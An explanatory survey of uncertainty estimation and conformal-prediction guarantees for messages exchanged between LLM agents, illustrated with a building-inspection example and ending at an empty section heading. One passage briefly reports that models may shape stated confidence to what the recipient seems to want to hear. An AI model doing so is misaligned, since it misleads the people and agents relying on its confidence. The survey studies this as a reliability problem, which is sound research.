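# Uncertainty estimates and probabilistic guarantees for information passed between LLM agents

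## Agents, messages and what a probabilistic guarantee says

An LLM agent is a large language model that takes steps toward a task, using tools or exchanging messages with other agents. Developers now build systems in which several agents share a job, each working partly from text that another wrote. That text reads equally well whether it is right or wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to attach an uncertainty estimate to each message, which is a number meant to measure how likely the message is to be wrong. In some cases they have also tried to prove a statement about how often errors will get through.

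We use one small example throughout. A property manager wants to know whether a building needs an inspection that the law requires for buildings built before 1980. A search agent looks up the building and passes on the date 1978. An analyst agent compares this date with the cut-off and passes on the conclusion that the building needs the inspection. A writer agent then turns the conclusion into a letter to the owner. If the building actually dates from 1987 and the web page had two digits swapped, the letter is wrong, even though the analyst and the writer each did their own step correctly.

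A message is any output of one agent that another agent receives as input, whether an answer, a list, a plan or free text. The sender produces the message and the receiver uses it, so the analyst agent receives the date and sends the conclusion. An execution graph is a diagram of one run in which each output is a node, with arrows leading to it from the earlier outputs it used. In this example, one arrow runs from the date to the conclusion and another from the conclusion to the letter. If the writer agent also reads the date directly, a third arrow runs from the date to the letter. Someone who finds the error later can follow the arrows back to the search agent's output, but the graph doesn't show how likely any output was to be wrong.

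### What it means for a message to be valid

A probability attached to a message must refer to a specific event, and there are at least three candidates. The date 1978 is true if the building dates from that year, and it is supported if the page the search agent read gives that year. The analyst's conclusion is faithful if it follows from the message the analyst received. In the example of the misprinted page, the date and the conclusion are both false, even though the date is supported and the conclusion is faithful.

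Truth, support and faithfulness each need their own labels. Checking truth requires the building records, while checking support requires only the web page and checking faithfulness only the two messages. Labels for support and faithfulness are tempting because they are easier to collect, but an estimate that predicts them very well may still be bad at predicting whether the owner owes an inspection.

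The event that a probability refers to can also change as agents pass the number along. In their survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call what an estimate is about its "object of concern", and point out that this object can shift during a run while the number stays the same. If the search agent attaches 0.9 to the date and the writer agent copies the 0.9 into the letter, an estimate about a web page is now attached to a claim about a legal duty, whose probability no agent estimated.

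### Where the demand for guarantees comes from

In *Position*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), from the universities of Liverpool and Southampton, set out what a provable version of all this would have to provide. They worry that one agent's hallucination (fluent but false text) becomes another agent's valid input, and that further exchanges then reinforce it. They argue that the usual remedies fall short because prompt engineering scales poorly, human review takes too much labour, and a language model acting as judge is open to the same biases as the agents it judges. They acknowledge that methods using uncertainty estimates have improved performance, but say these lack theoretical assurances and depend on open-source models.

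Hu and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs and combining provenance records, which show where each piece of information came from, with uncertainty estimates. The system could then "trace and validate information propagation with probabilistic guarantees". The paper contains no working system, theorem or experiment. They say that multi-agent systems still lack uncertainty measures that both account for the history of the agents' exchanges and establish verifiable statistical bounds.

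In October, the same nine authors published *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), in which they rate ten kinds of multi-agent application, from software development to disease simulation, on how each handles uncertainty. They give partial marks to three (debate, gaming and scientific discovery) and no marks to the other seven. They also sound more cautious about conformal prediction, the statistical method behind most of the guarantees in this field. In February they had cited conformal-style guarantees as already in use for collective decisions, but here they write that the method is not yet widely used across whole multi-agent systems in safety-critical domains.

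An execution graph provides the provenance half of the proposal. The other half depends on the kind of number attached to the nodes, and people use "confidence" for numbers with very different properties.

### Ranking scores, calibrated probabilities and guarantees

A ranking score only orders messages by risk. A message with an uncertainty score of 0.7 ranks as riskier than one with 0.4, but the 0.7 has no meaning by itself, since multiplying every score by 100 would give the same ranking.

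The usual measure of a ranking score is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose the search agent returns five dates. The two wrong ones have uncertainty scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and the three right ones have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong date has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong date and a right one, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that ordered the dates at random would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1.

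A calibrated probability makes a stronger claim, because the size of the number now matters. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a set of answers departs from this. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

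ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Say the search agent answers 200 questions. It states a confidence of 0.9 on 100 of them and gets 70 right, and it states 0.6 on the other 100 and gets 50 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.1, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.15.

An agent can have a perfect AUROC and a poor ECE, or a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance. Suppose the search agent returns 100 dates, 60 right and 40 wrong, and states a confidence of 0.99 on every right date and 0.95 on every wrong one. AUROC is 1 because every wrong date has a lower confidence than every right date. Calibration is poor because none of the dates at 0.95 is right, and ECE is about 0.39 (0.37 if both values fall in one bin, since ECE depends partly on where the bins are drawn). If the agent instead states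 0.6 on all 100 dates, its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which dates to check.

Of these two bad scores, the one that ranks well is easier to repair. With some labelled examples, a developer can replace 0.99 with 1 and 0.95 with 0, which keeps the order and removes the calibration error. The other score gives every date the same number, so replacing that number can't separate right dates from wrong ones.

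The property a receiver needs depends on how it uses the score. Xia and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where someone uses a score to decide which outputs to inspect, from runtime control, where the score directly determines the next step. Diagnosis mainly requires a useful ordering, while runtime control requires thresholds that stay meaningful. In the example above, a person who checks the 40 least confident dates will find every error, but an analyst agent that accepts any date with confidence of at least 0.9 will accept all 40 wrong ones.

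AUROC and ECE measure how a score performed on outputs that someone has already checked. A guarantee is a theorem that, under a stated assumption, a certain procedure will fail no more than a chosen share of the time on outputs that no one has checked yet. That share is the error level, alpha, so a 90% guarantee has alpha = 0.1. An agent may have an excellent ECE on last month's questions and no guarantee for today's. A procedure can also have a valid guarantee when the agent it uses gives badly calibrated probabilities.

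### Split conformal prediction step by step

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s on, and Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the simpler "split" version in 2002. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the procedure in a general form that applies directly to the search agent. We assume the agent assigns a probability to each candidate year. Methods for getting these probabilities from a language model vary a good deal, but the procedure works with any of them.

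1. Fix a nonconformity score, a number that is high when a candidate answer fits the model's output badly. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the agent gives to the candidate, so a year with probability 0.6 has a score of 0.4.
2. Collect n questions with known answers that played no part in training the agent or in choosing the score. These are the calibration cases. For each one, compute the score of the right answer.
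3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − alpha)), where ceil means rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold. The candidates that remain form the prediction set.

It is essential that the labelled cases are held out of training. A model tends to fit the examples it learned from better than new ones, so scores computed on those examples come out too low, which makes the threshold too low as well. Calibration questions whose answers a language model memorised in training are therefore a poor guide to new questions.

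With n = 99 and alpha = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose this threshold is 0.85. The procedure keeps every year the agent gives a probability of at least 0.15. For the building, the agent gives 0.60 to 1978, 0.25 to 1987, 0.10 to 1979 and the remaining 0.05 to other years. The scores of the three named years are 0.40, 0.75 and 0.90, so the prediction set contains 1978 and 1987. The message to the analyst agent changes from "1978" to "1978 or 1987". Because the two years lie on opposite sides of the cut-off, the analyst can no longer conclude that the building needs the inspection, and it has a reason to ask for another source.

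*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a one-paragraph proof that such sets contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, and credits the result to Vovk and colleagues. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this assumption.

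The score of the new question's right answer and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores, and we assume for now that no two are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so each rank has probability 1/100. The prediction set contains the right answer exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when at most 89 calibration scores are below the new score, which places it among the 90 smallest of the 100 scores. The probability of that is 90/100.

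For general n and alpha, the same reasoning gives coverage of k/(n + 1), which is never less than 1 − alpha because k is (n + 1)(1 − alpha) rounded up. The "+ 1" counts the new case itself. With 100 calibration cases and alpha = 0.1, the formula gives rank 91. Taking the 90th smallest score instead, because 90 is 90% of 100, would give coverage of 90/101, or about 89.1%, just short of the 90% target. With fewer than nine calibration cases at the same alpha, k exceeds n, so there is no kth smallest score and the procedure has to return every possible answer.

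Tied scores can make the prediction sets larger than necessary, though the coverage guarantee still holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage exceeds 1 − alpha by at most 1/(n + 1) plus the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. The probability of a tie could be large for an agent that states its confidence only in round figures such as 0.9 or 0.95.

The argument does not depend on the quality of the agent. A poor search agent gets the same 90% coverage as a good one, but its lists of years are longer. This generality makes the method attractive for language models, whose inner workings are hard to analyze, but it also means that coverage alone is weak evidence of usefulness. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the extreme example of a procedure that ignores the question and returns the full set of possible answers with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise,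 which has coverage of exactly 90%. A receiver therefore also needs to look at the size of the sets.

### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee concerns marginal coverage, or coverage averaged over all cases. Suppose 80% of the property manager's questions concern well-documented buildings, where the prediction sets contain the right year 97% of the time, and 20% concern obscure ones, where they contain it 62% of the time. Average coverage is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90, so the 90% guarantee holds even though the sets miss the right year for 38% of questions about obscure buildings.

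Conditional coverage means at least 90% coverage for each particular question, given everything one can observe about it. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats it as a separate and stronger requirement than marginal coverage, and recommends measuring how close a method with marginal coverage comes to it. If questions fall into a few groups fixed in advance, the manager can compute a threshold for each group, such as one from the well-documented calibration cases and another from the obscure ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage then reaches 90% within each group. This takes more labelled cases, since every group needs its own. No useful procedure can guarantee the same coverage for every individual question without further assumptions.

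The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, which is easier to overlook. The rank argument treats the 99 calibration cases as random along with the new one, but in practice a developer draws one calibration set, computes one threshold and uses it for months. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) stresses that the guarantee applies to a predictor before calibration, or equivalently to the average over all possible calibration sets. The threshold from the developer's one set may cover more or less than 90% of new cases.

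If the scores are continuous and the cases are independent draws from one population, a somewhat stronger condition than exchangeability, we can calculate exactly how unlucky a calibration set can be. Call the long-run share of new questions covered by one fixed threshold the realised coverage. It equals the share of right-answer scores in the population that are at or below the threshold. If we replace each of the n calibration scores with the share of the population at or below it, the results behave like n independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the kth smallest calibration score, so the realised coverage is the kth smallest of these numbers, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), the coverage figure from the rank argument. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the marginal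 guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail of the distribution gives the chance of a bad calibration.

For alpha = 0.1 the Beta law gives the following figures. The mean is 90% in every row.

| Calibration cases | Threshold | Standard deviation of realised coverage | Chance of realised coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest score | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 99 | 90th smallest score | 3.0 points | 6% |
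| 999 | 900th smallest score | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

The theorem holds with 99 labelled questions, but there is about a one in 17 chance that the search agent's sets will contain the right year less than 85% of the time for as long as the threshold stays in use. A small calibration set does not lower expected coverage below the nominal level. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the two are equal whenever (n + 1)(1 − alpha) is a whole number, and that expected coverage is otherwise slightly higher because of rounding.

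A developer can guard against a bad calibration draw by using a more conservative threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to run the same procedure at a lower error level so that realised coverage reaches the target with a chosen probability. With 99 calibration cases, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives realised coverage of at least 90% in about 97 out of 100 calibration draws, but it makes the prediction sets longer.

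Neither kind of average gives a probability for an individual message. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* notes that one cannot state the probability that a specific prediction set contains the right answer. The building either dates from 1978 or 1987, or it does not. A "90%" attached to that message describes the procedure that produced it. If an analyst agent multiplies the figure into its own calculation as the chance that this particular list is right, the theorem does not cover that use. The figure also depends on the labels in the calibration set. If the developer marked a year as right whenever the web page gave it, the 90% is coverage of the page's year, including any misprints.

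Everything above assumes exchangeability, which depends on how the questions arrive, and the agent's developer may not control that. If the manager calibrates on city-centre buildings with good public records and then asks about farm buildings, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks, and the proof fails at that step. The same thing can happen even if the subject stays the same, when other agents decide which questions reach the search agent and how they are worded.

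## What uncertainty estimates for language models measure, and where they fail

Split conformal prediction needs a score for every candidate answer. So far we have assumed that the search agent has these scores, such as 0.60 for 1978 and 0.25 for 1987, but language models don't provide them directly. Researchers have built several kinds of estimator to obtain them, which differ in what they measure, what access to the model they need, and how much computation they use.

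In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) review 120 papers on these estimators and test a few of the less compute-intensive ones on recorded agent runs. They argue that researchers designed most of the methods for a single question and answer, whereas many of an agent's failures come from earlier steps, tools and other agents.

### Five sources of uncertainty

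Lin and colleagues distinguish five sources of uncertainty and pair each with typical responses. Applied to the building inspection, their scheme looks like this:

| Source | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric: the task is ambiguous or noisy | The manager asks about "the Mill Road building" but looks after two there | Ask which one |
| Epistemic: the model lacks knowledge | The model's training data contained nothing about the building | Look it up, or hand the question to someone else |
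| Tools and environment | The web page has two digits swapped | Check another source |
| Accumulation over steps | The analyst agent compares the wrong date with the cut-off | Go back and redo the earlier step |
| Other agents | Two search agents built on one model agree on the same wrong date | Weigh claims by reliability and keep dissenting answers |

A single number combines all of these. If the search agent sends "1978, confidence 0.6", the analyst can't tell whether to question the manager or search again. The misprint is even harder to catch, because the error is on the page and examining the model won't reveal it.

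### How the estimators compute a score

A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The sequence probability of an answer is the product of these probabilities:

P(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

This requires no computation beyond generating the answer, but long answers get low probabilities just for being long. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of 0.36. Averaging the log-probabilities per token reduces this effect, though Lin and colleagues caution that length can still distort an evaluation. If longer answers are more often wrong, a score that mostly tracks length will have a good AUROC even if it contains no other information about the answer.

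A language model spreads probability over wordings as well as facts. Suppose the model gives 0.3 to "1978", 0.2 to "built in 1978" and 0.1 to "it dates from 1978". Together, these give the fact a probability of 0.6, but the most likely string has only 0.3.

The simplest alternative is stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, where the prompt tells the model to give a number for its confidence along with its answer. This works with any model that returns text. However, models tend to give high, round numbers, and training on human preferences can make this worse. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, stated confidence between 90% and 98% on maths and trivia questions, while its accuracy was between 73% and 79%.

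A model's stated confidence also depends on how the prompt asks for it, and models may adjust it to what the recipient seems to want to hear. This is especially worrying when the recipient is an agent that will use the number as evidence. Stated confidence can also be well calibrated on average without describing the model's internal process for a particular answer.

Self-evaluation, often written P(True), computes a confidence score from token probabilities instead of asking the model to state a number. A second prompt gives the model the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and found that it was better calibrated in larger models, especially when the prompt also included other sampled answers for comparison. The method requires access to token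 probabilities and a short extra call.

Probes use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Usually a developer collects answers labelled right or wrong and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. Running a trained probe takes so little computation that it can be done at every step of an agent's work, but it requires access to the model's internals. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions still works when an agent has to choose the right action in a long task.

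The fifth kind of estimate compares repeated answers to the same question. Its best-known version is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023.

| Estimator | Access needed | Model calls per message |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | 1 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 1, with a few extra tokens |
| Self-evaluation, P(True) | Token probabilities | 1, plus a short second call |
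| Agreement among samples | Text only for most versions | About 10, plus comparisons |
| Probe | Internal activations | About 1, after training |

### Semantic entropy, and agreement on a wrong answer

Semantic entropy deals with the spread over wordings by grouping answers that mean the same. One samples several answers, typically about ten, and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. A separate language model usually makes this judgement. Ten answers give 45 pairs and, with both directions checked, up to 90 judgements. If p(C) is the probability of cluster C, then

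semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) ln p(C).

The original version computes p(C) by summing the sequence probabilities of the answers in cluster C. When those probabilities are hidden, a discrete version uses the fraction of samples that fall in the cluster.

Suppose six of the search agent's ten answers mean 1978, three mean 1987 and one means 1979. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

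−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The score of 0.90 is a useful warning here, since the building dates from 1987 and the most common answer is wrong.

Now suppose the agent reads the page with the misprint and answers 1978 all ten times. The answers form one cluster with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the semantic entropy is 0. This is the lowest possible score, and the agent would get the same score if it gave the right year ten times.

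Agreement measures how much an agent's answers vary, so it can't detect an error that the agent repeats in every answer. Drawing more samples hardly helps. If the agent gives the same wrong year 99% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it about 90% of the time. A misprint can cause this kind of error, and so can a false belief learned in training.

A developer can still calibrate such a score. For example, if 92% of the unanimous answers in a labelled set were right, the developer can assign 0.92 to every unanimous answer. But because they all get the same score, it can't be used to tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

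Consistent errors can also make conformal prediction sets uninformative. Suppose the developer uses each year's share of the samples as its probability. When the right year never appears among the ten samples, its nonconformity score is 1, the maximum. With 99 calibration cases and alpha = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, so ten such cases are enough to raise the threshold to 1. The procedure then keeps every possible year, which preserves coverage but does nothing to narrow down the answer.

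Semantic entropy is also harder to apply to actions than to answers. Two differently worded database queries may return the same records, and repeating a request may give a different result if the database has changed. Whether two actions are equivalent depends on the task, so a model that compares the meaning of sentences can't determine it.

### Why a calibrated model still makes up rare facts

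*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that better calibration cannot eliminate false messages about one kind of fact, under one definition of "calibrated".

Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from other facts using a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of a novel's publication year, and a building's construction year is similar. Arithmetic truths are not arbitrary in this sense because they follow from rules.

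The argument starts from a statistical estimate by Good and Turing. If each training document states one fact, the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once in the sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next document will state a new fact. For example, if 20% of the documents state a fact that appears in no other document, the next document has about a 20% chance of stating a new one.

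A model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if it generates statements about as often as they occur in natural text. To match those frequencies, it must devote about 20% of its output to statements that were not in its training data. Most of that 20% will be false, because far more of the possible unseen statements are false than true and the model cannot distinguish between them.

In its simplest form, the bound holds with probability at least 99% over training sets:

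hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible false statements) − 7/√n

The proof assumes that the training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution and contain no errors, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes a regularity condition, which here means that the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) notes that without this condition, a weaker version of the bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough.

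The term with the factor 300 can make the bound uninformative. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on a million documents, and 20% of facts appear only once. If each document gives only a building's construction year and there are 150 plausible years, each true statement has 149 false rivals. The term is then 300/149, or about 2, so the lower bound is negative. (Kalai and Vempala's text gives a smaller constant of 60 in one place, but the bound is still negative with that value.) If each document instead names the year, the architect and the contractor together, with a million plausible false combinations for each true one, the term almost vanishes and the model must make up at least 19% of its statements.

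The formula is also unsuitable for predicting an actual error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tests the relationship empirically and reports that its coefficients vary a good deal between models and datasets.

Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Training after the first stage can reduce it, though the model becomes somewhat less calibrated. Looking facts up in a database can also reduce it. They see no statistical reason for a model to misreport a document in its context, and the search agent works from such documents.

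The theorem is about how often a model generates a statement, not how much confidence it attaches to that statement. A model could make up a construction year and correctly give it a confidence of 0.1. The theorem is therefore compatible with calibrated uncertainty estimates, and it gives a reason to want them.

### Uncertainty that changes during a run

Scoring each answer assumes that the question is fixed. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that this assumption fails once an agent can ask questions back. They mainly criticize dividing uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which cannot be reduced.

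Kirchhof and colleagues show that researchers disagree about what epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty mean, even in a toy case where a learner has narrowed things down to two possibilities, that the answer is certainly yes or that it is certainly no. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it depends on how many remain. Estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which epistemic and aleatoric estimators had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

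The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty moves during a conversation. The manager's ambiguous "Mill Road building" looks like irreducible uncertainty until the agent asks which building is meant. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore want research on missing information in requests, on follow-up questions that supply it, and on expressing uncertainty in words. The analyst agent learns more from "The page says 1978 but the register says 1987" than from a confidence of 0.6. They accept that numerical estimates remain useful for some tasks, and a threshold rule still needs a number. Their argument is about agents and human users, but the analyst example suggests that it also applies to messages between agents.

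Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) attempt a general formulation in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*. They treat a run as a sequence of actions by the agent and observations from users and tools, and write its total uncertainty U as a sum:

U(run) = U(initial request) + Σ [U(action, given the history) + U(observation, given the action and state)]

Work on single answers usually includes only the uncertainty of the answer given the question. Work on multi-step reasoning adds terms for the later steps but still leaves out the observations.

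Their most important point is that uncertainty can fall as an agent gathers information. Suppose the search agent, which gave the three years probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, consults the land register and now gives 0.97 to 1987 and 0.02 and 0.01 to the other years. The entropy drops from 0.90 to about 0.15. But no term in the sum can be negative, so consulting the register cannot lower the running total, and an agent that checks may end with a higher total than one that guesses. Oh and colleagues conclude that an estimator has to treat information-seeking actions differently from others, but they offer this as a direction for research and do not yet have a tested method.

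Averaging token-based scores and stated confidence over the turns of each run predicted failure poorly on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 across retail and telecom tasks, in many cases close to chance. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

Oh and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the user's messages with those from the model that simulated the user and wrote them. The two sets of values differed markedly, so the probability that a receiver's model assigns to the words of a message is a poor substitute for the sender's uncertainty.

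Limited access and computation narrow the choice further. Many of the strongest models are closed, and Oh and colleagues point out that their providers do not consistently supply token probabilities. Without them, sequence probability and P(True) cannot be computed. Sampling needs only text, but taking ten samples at each of 50 steps requires 500 generations. Repeating a whole run ten times may not be possible, because the writer agent would send the owner a letter each time. For many agents, these limits leave only stated confidence.

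### How well stated confidence works during agent runs

Lin and colleagues tested stated confidence on complete runs. At every step, the agent gave its confidence in the current action and forecast the probability that the whole task would succeed. They compared each forecast with the final outcome and calculated ECE over all these pairs, which they called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE). As a baseline, they predicted success only from the number of steps taken so far.

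The experiments used 300 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 134 games from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps.

| Task and model | Success rate | Forecast: TC-ECE | Forecast: AUROC | Step count: TC-ECE | Step count: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 0.125 | 0.59 | 0.046 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 0.209 | 0.53 | 0.021 | 0.76 |
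| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.650 | 0.29 | 0.009 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA the forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step count did, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld the step count was clearly better. For Llama the forecast ranked runs worse than chance. The models also differ between the tasks, so the task alone may not explain the reversal, but it is a good reason not to assume that a result from one setting holds in another.

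An overall TC-ECE can hide errors that cancel out. On HotpotQA, Qwen's forecast was on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, although only 15 runs reached the sixth step. Forecasts became too optimistic late in the run in every configuration Lin and colleagues tested. On ALFWorld, Qwen made its first mistake about a third of the way through a run and Llama about a fifth of the way through, and both models' average confidence in the mistaken action was above 0.84. Fewer than one in ten runs with a mistake succeeded.

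Recalibration helps with only part of this. Fitting the Llama forecasts to the actual outcomes reduced TC-ECE from 0.650 to below 0.001, but the fitted forecasts were nearly constant, like those of the agent that states 0.6 for every date, and their AUROC was 0.50. On HotpotQA, 25 labelled runs were usually enough to improve calibration, but even many more did not improve the ranking.

Calibrated confidence in each step also doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A confidence of 0.5 is right for each step, and multiplying the two confidences gives 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. If one step instead succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

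In their data, though, overconfidence in single steps caused more of the prediction error than dependence between steps. For chains of four maths questions answered in one shared context, multiplying the stated confidences predicted 84% success on average, but the actual figure was 42%. Multiplying the true accuracies would have given 37%, only slightly too low.

### Results for models released in 2026

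Most of these runs used small or older models. Calibration results for models released in 2026 are few and mixed. When Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it got more questions right than Qwen (72%), but its forecasts were worse calibrated (TC-ECE of 0.248) and too high at every step.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests agents that answer questions from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, averaging about 98%, and got about 82% of them right. With buried evidence, a receiver that accepted every answer with confidence of at least 90% would have accepted 118 answers, 22 of them wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident with buried evidence.

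*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) tested twelve models on chemistry questions and found that one, Claude Opus 4.6, was nearly perfectly calibrated. Its average confidence was 0.838, its accuracy was 83.8% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.027. Many of the others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave almost uniformly high confidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to do better in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), with a Brier score of 0.103. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. But a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence would score 0.10, so this result is compatible with uniformly high confidence. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than models from the previous generation and worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating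 50%.

There is some evidence of progress on the narrower problem of making a model's verdicts agree with its stated confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do this better than older ones when judging whether a text is faithful to its source, though a verdict that agrees with the stated confidence can still be wrong.

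On much harder questions, stated confidence can still rank answers to some extent. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. After an audit removed 13, the model attempted the other 87, and its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714. The model picked the problems itself, so this figure does not cover conjectures it considered too hard.

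## Sending a confidence score with each message: DebUnc

An agent can send an uncertainty estimate with its message for the receiver to take into account. Researchers have mostly tried this in multi-agent debate, where several language models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then take a majority vote. Du and colleagues introduced this form of debate in 2023. In such debates, agents that started with the right answer can switch to a wrong one because it is worded confidently.

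In *DebUnc*, Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024) proposed measuring each agent's uncertainty and sending it with the agent's answer. In an earlier debate system, ReConcile (2023), agents stated their own confidence and the others could read it. DebUnc replaces the stated number with a measured one and can change how the receiver processes the message. Lin and colleagues describe the difference as discounting an unreliable message when it is received, not only at the final vote.

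### One round of debate

DebUnc uses three agents that run the same model. A round has four steps:

1. Each agent writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. An uncertainty metric turns the token probabilities of each answer into one number.
3. The system passes each answer and its number to the other agents.
4. Each agent reads what it has received and writes a revised answer.

The revised answers get new scores, and the cycle repeats. After the third round the majority answer wins.

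Yoffe and colleagues tested two practical metrics. Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each token and averages this over the answer. TokenSAR averages the tokens' negative log-probabilities, giving more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning. TokenSAR increased the running time by about 50% in one setup.

### Confidence written into the prompt

The simpler channel is text. The receiver's prompt lists the other agents' answers, each with a confidence from 1 to 10. To get this number, the system inverts each uncertainty u, so that c = 1/u, and rescales the results so that the n agents' confidences average 5:

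confidence of agent i = (5n − 1) × cᵢ / Σc + 1/n

It then rounds to a whole number and limits the result to between 1 and 10. In one DebUnc example, three agents calculate 17 + 16 × 3 + 24. They answer 69.8, 89 and 65, with uncertainties of 0.295, 0.146 and 0.314. The right answer is 89, and its confidence is 14 × 6.84/13.41 + 0.33 = 7.48, which rounds to 7. The other two answers get a 4.

These scores only compare the agents with one another. If three agents all have an uncertainty of 0.1, each gets a score of 5, and the same happens if they all have an uncertainty of 1. A receiver can't tell from the scores whether everyone is sure or everyone is guessing. The prompt also leaves out the receiver's own score, so an agent with a poor answer doesn't learn that its score is lower than the others'.

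### Confidence applied to the attention weights

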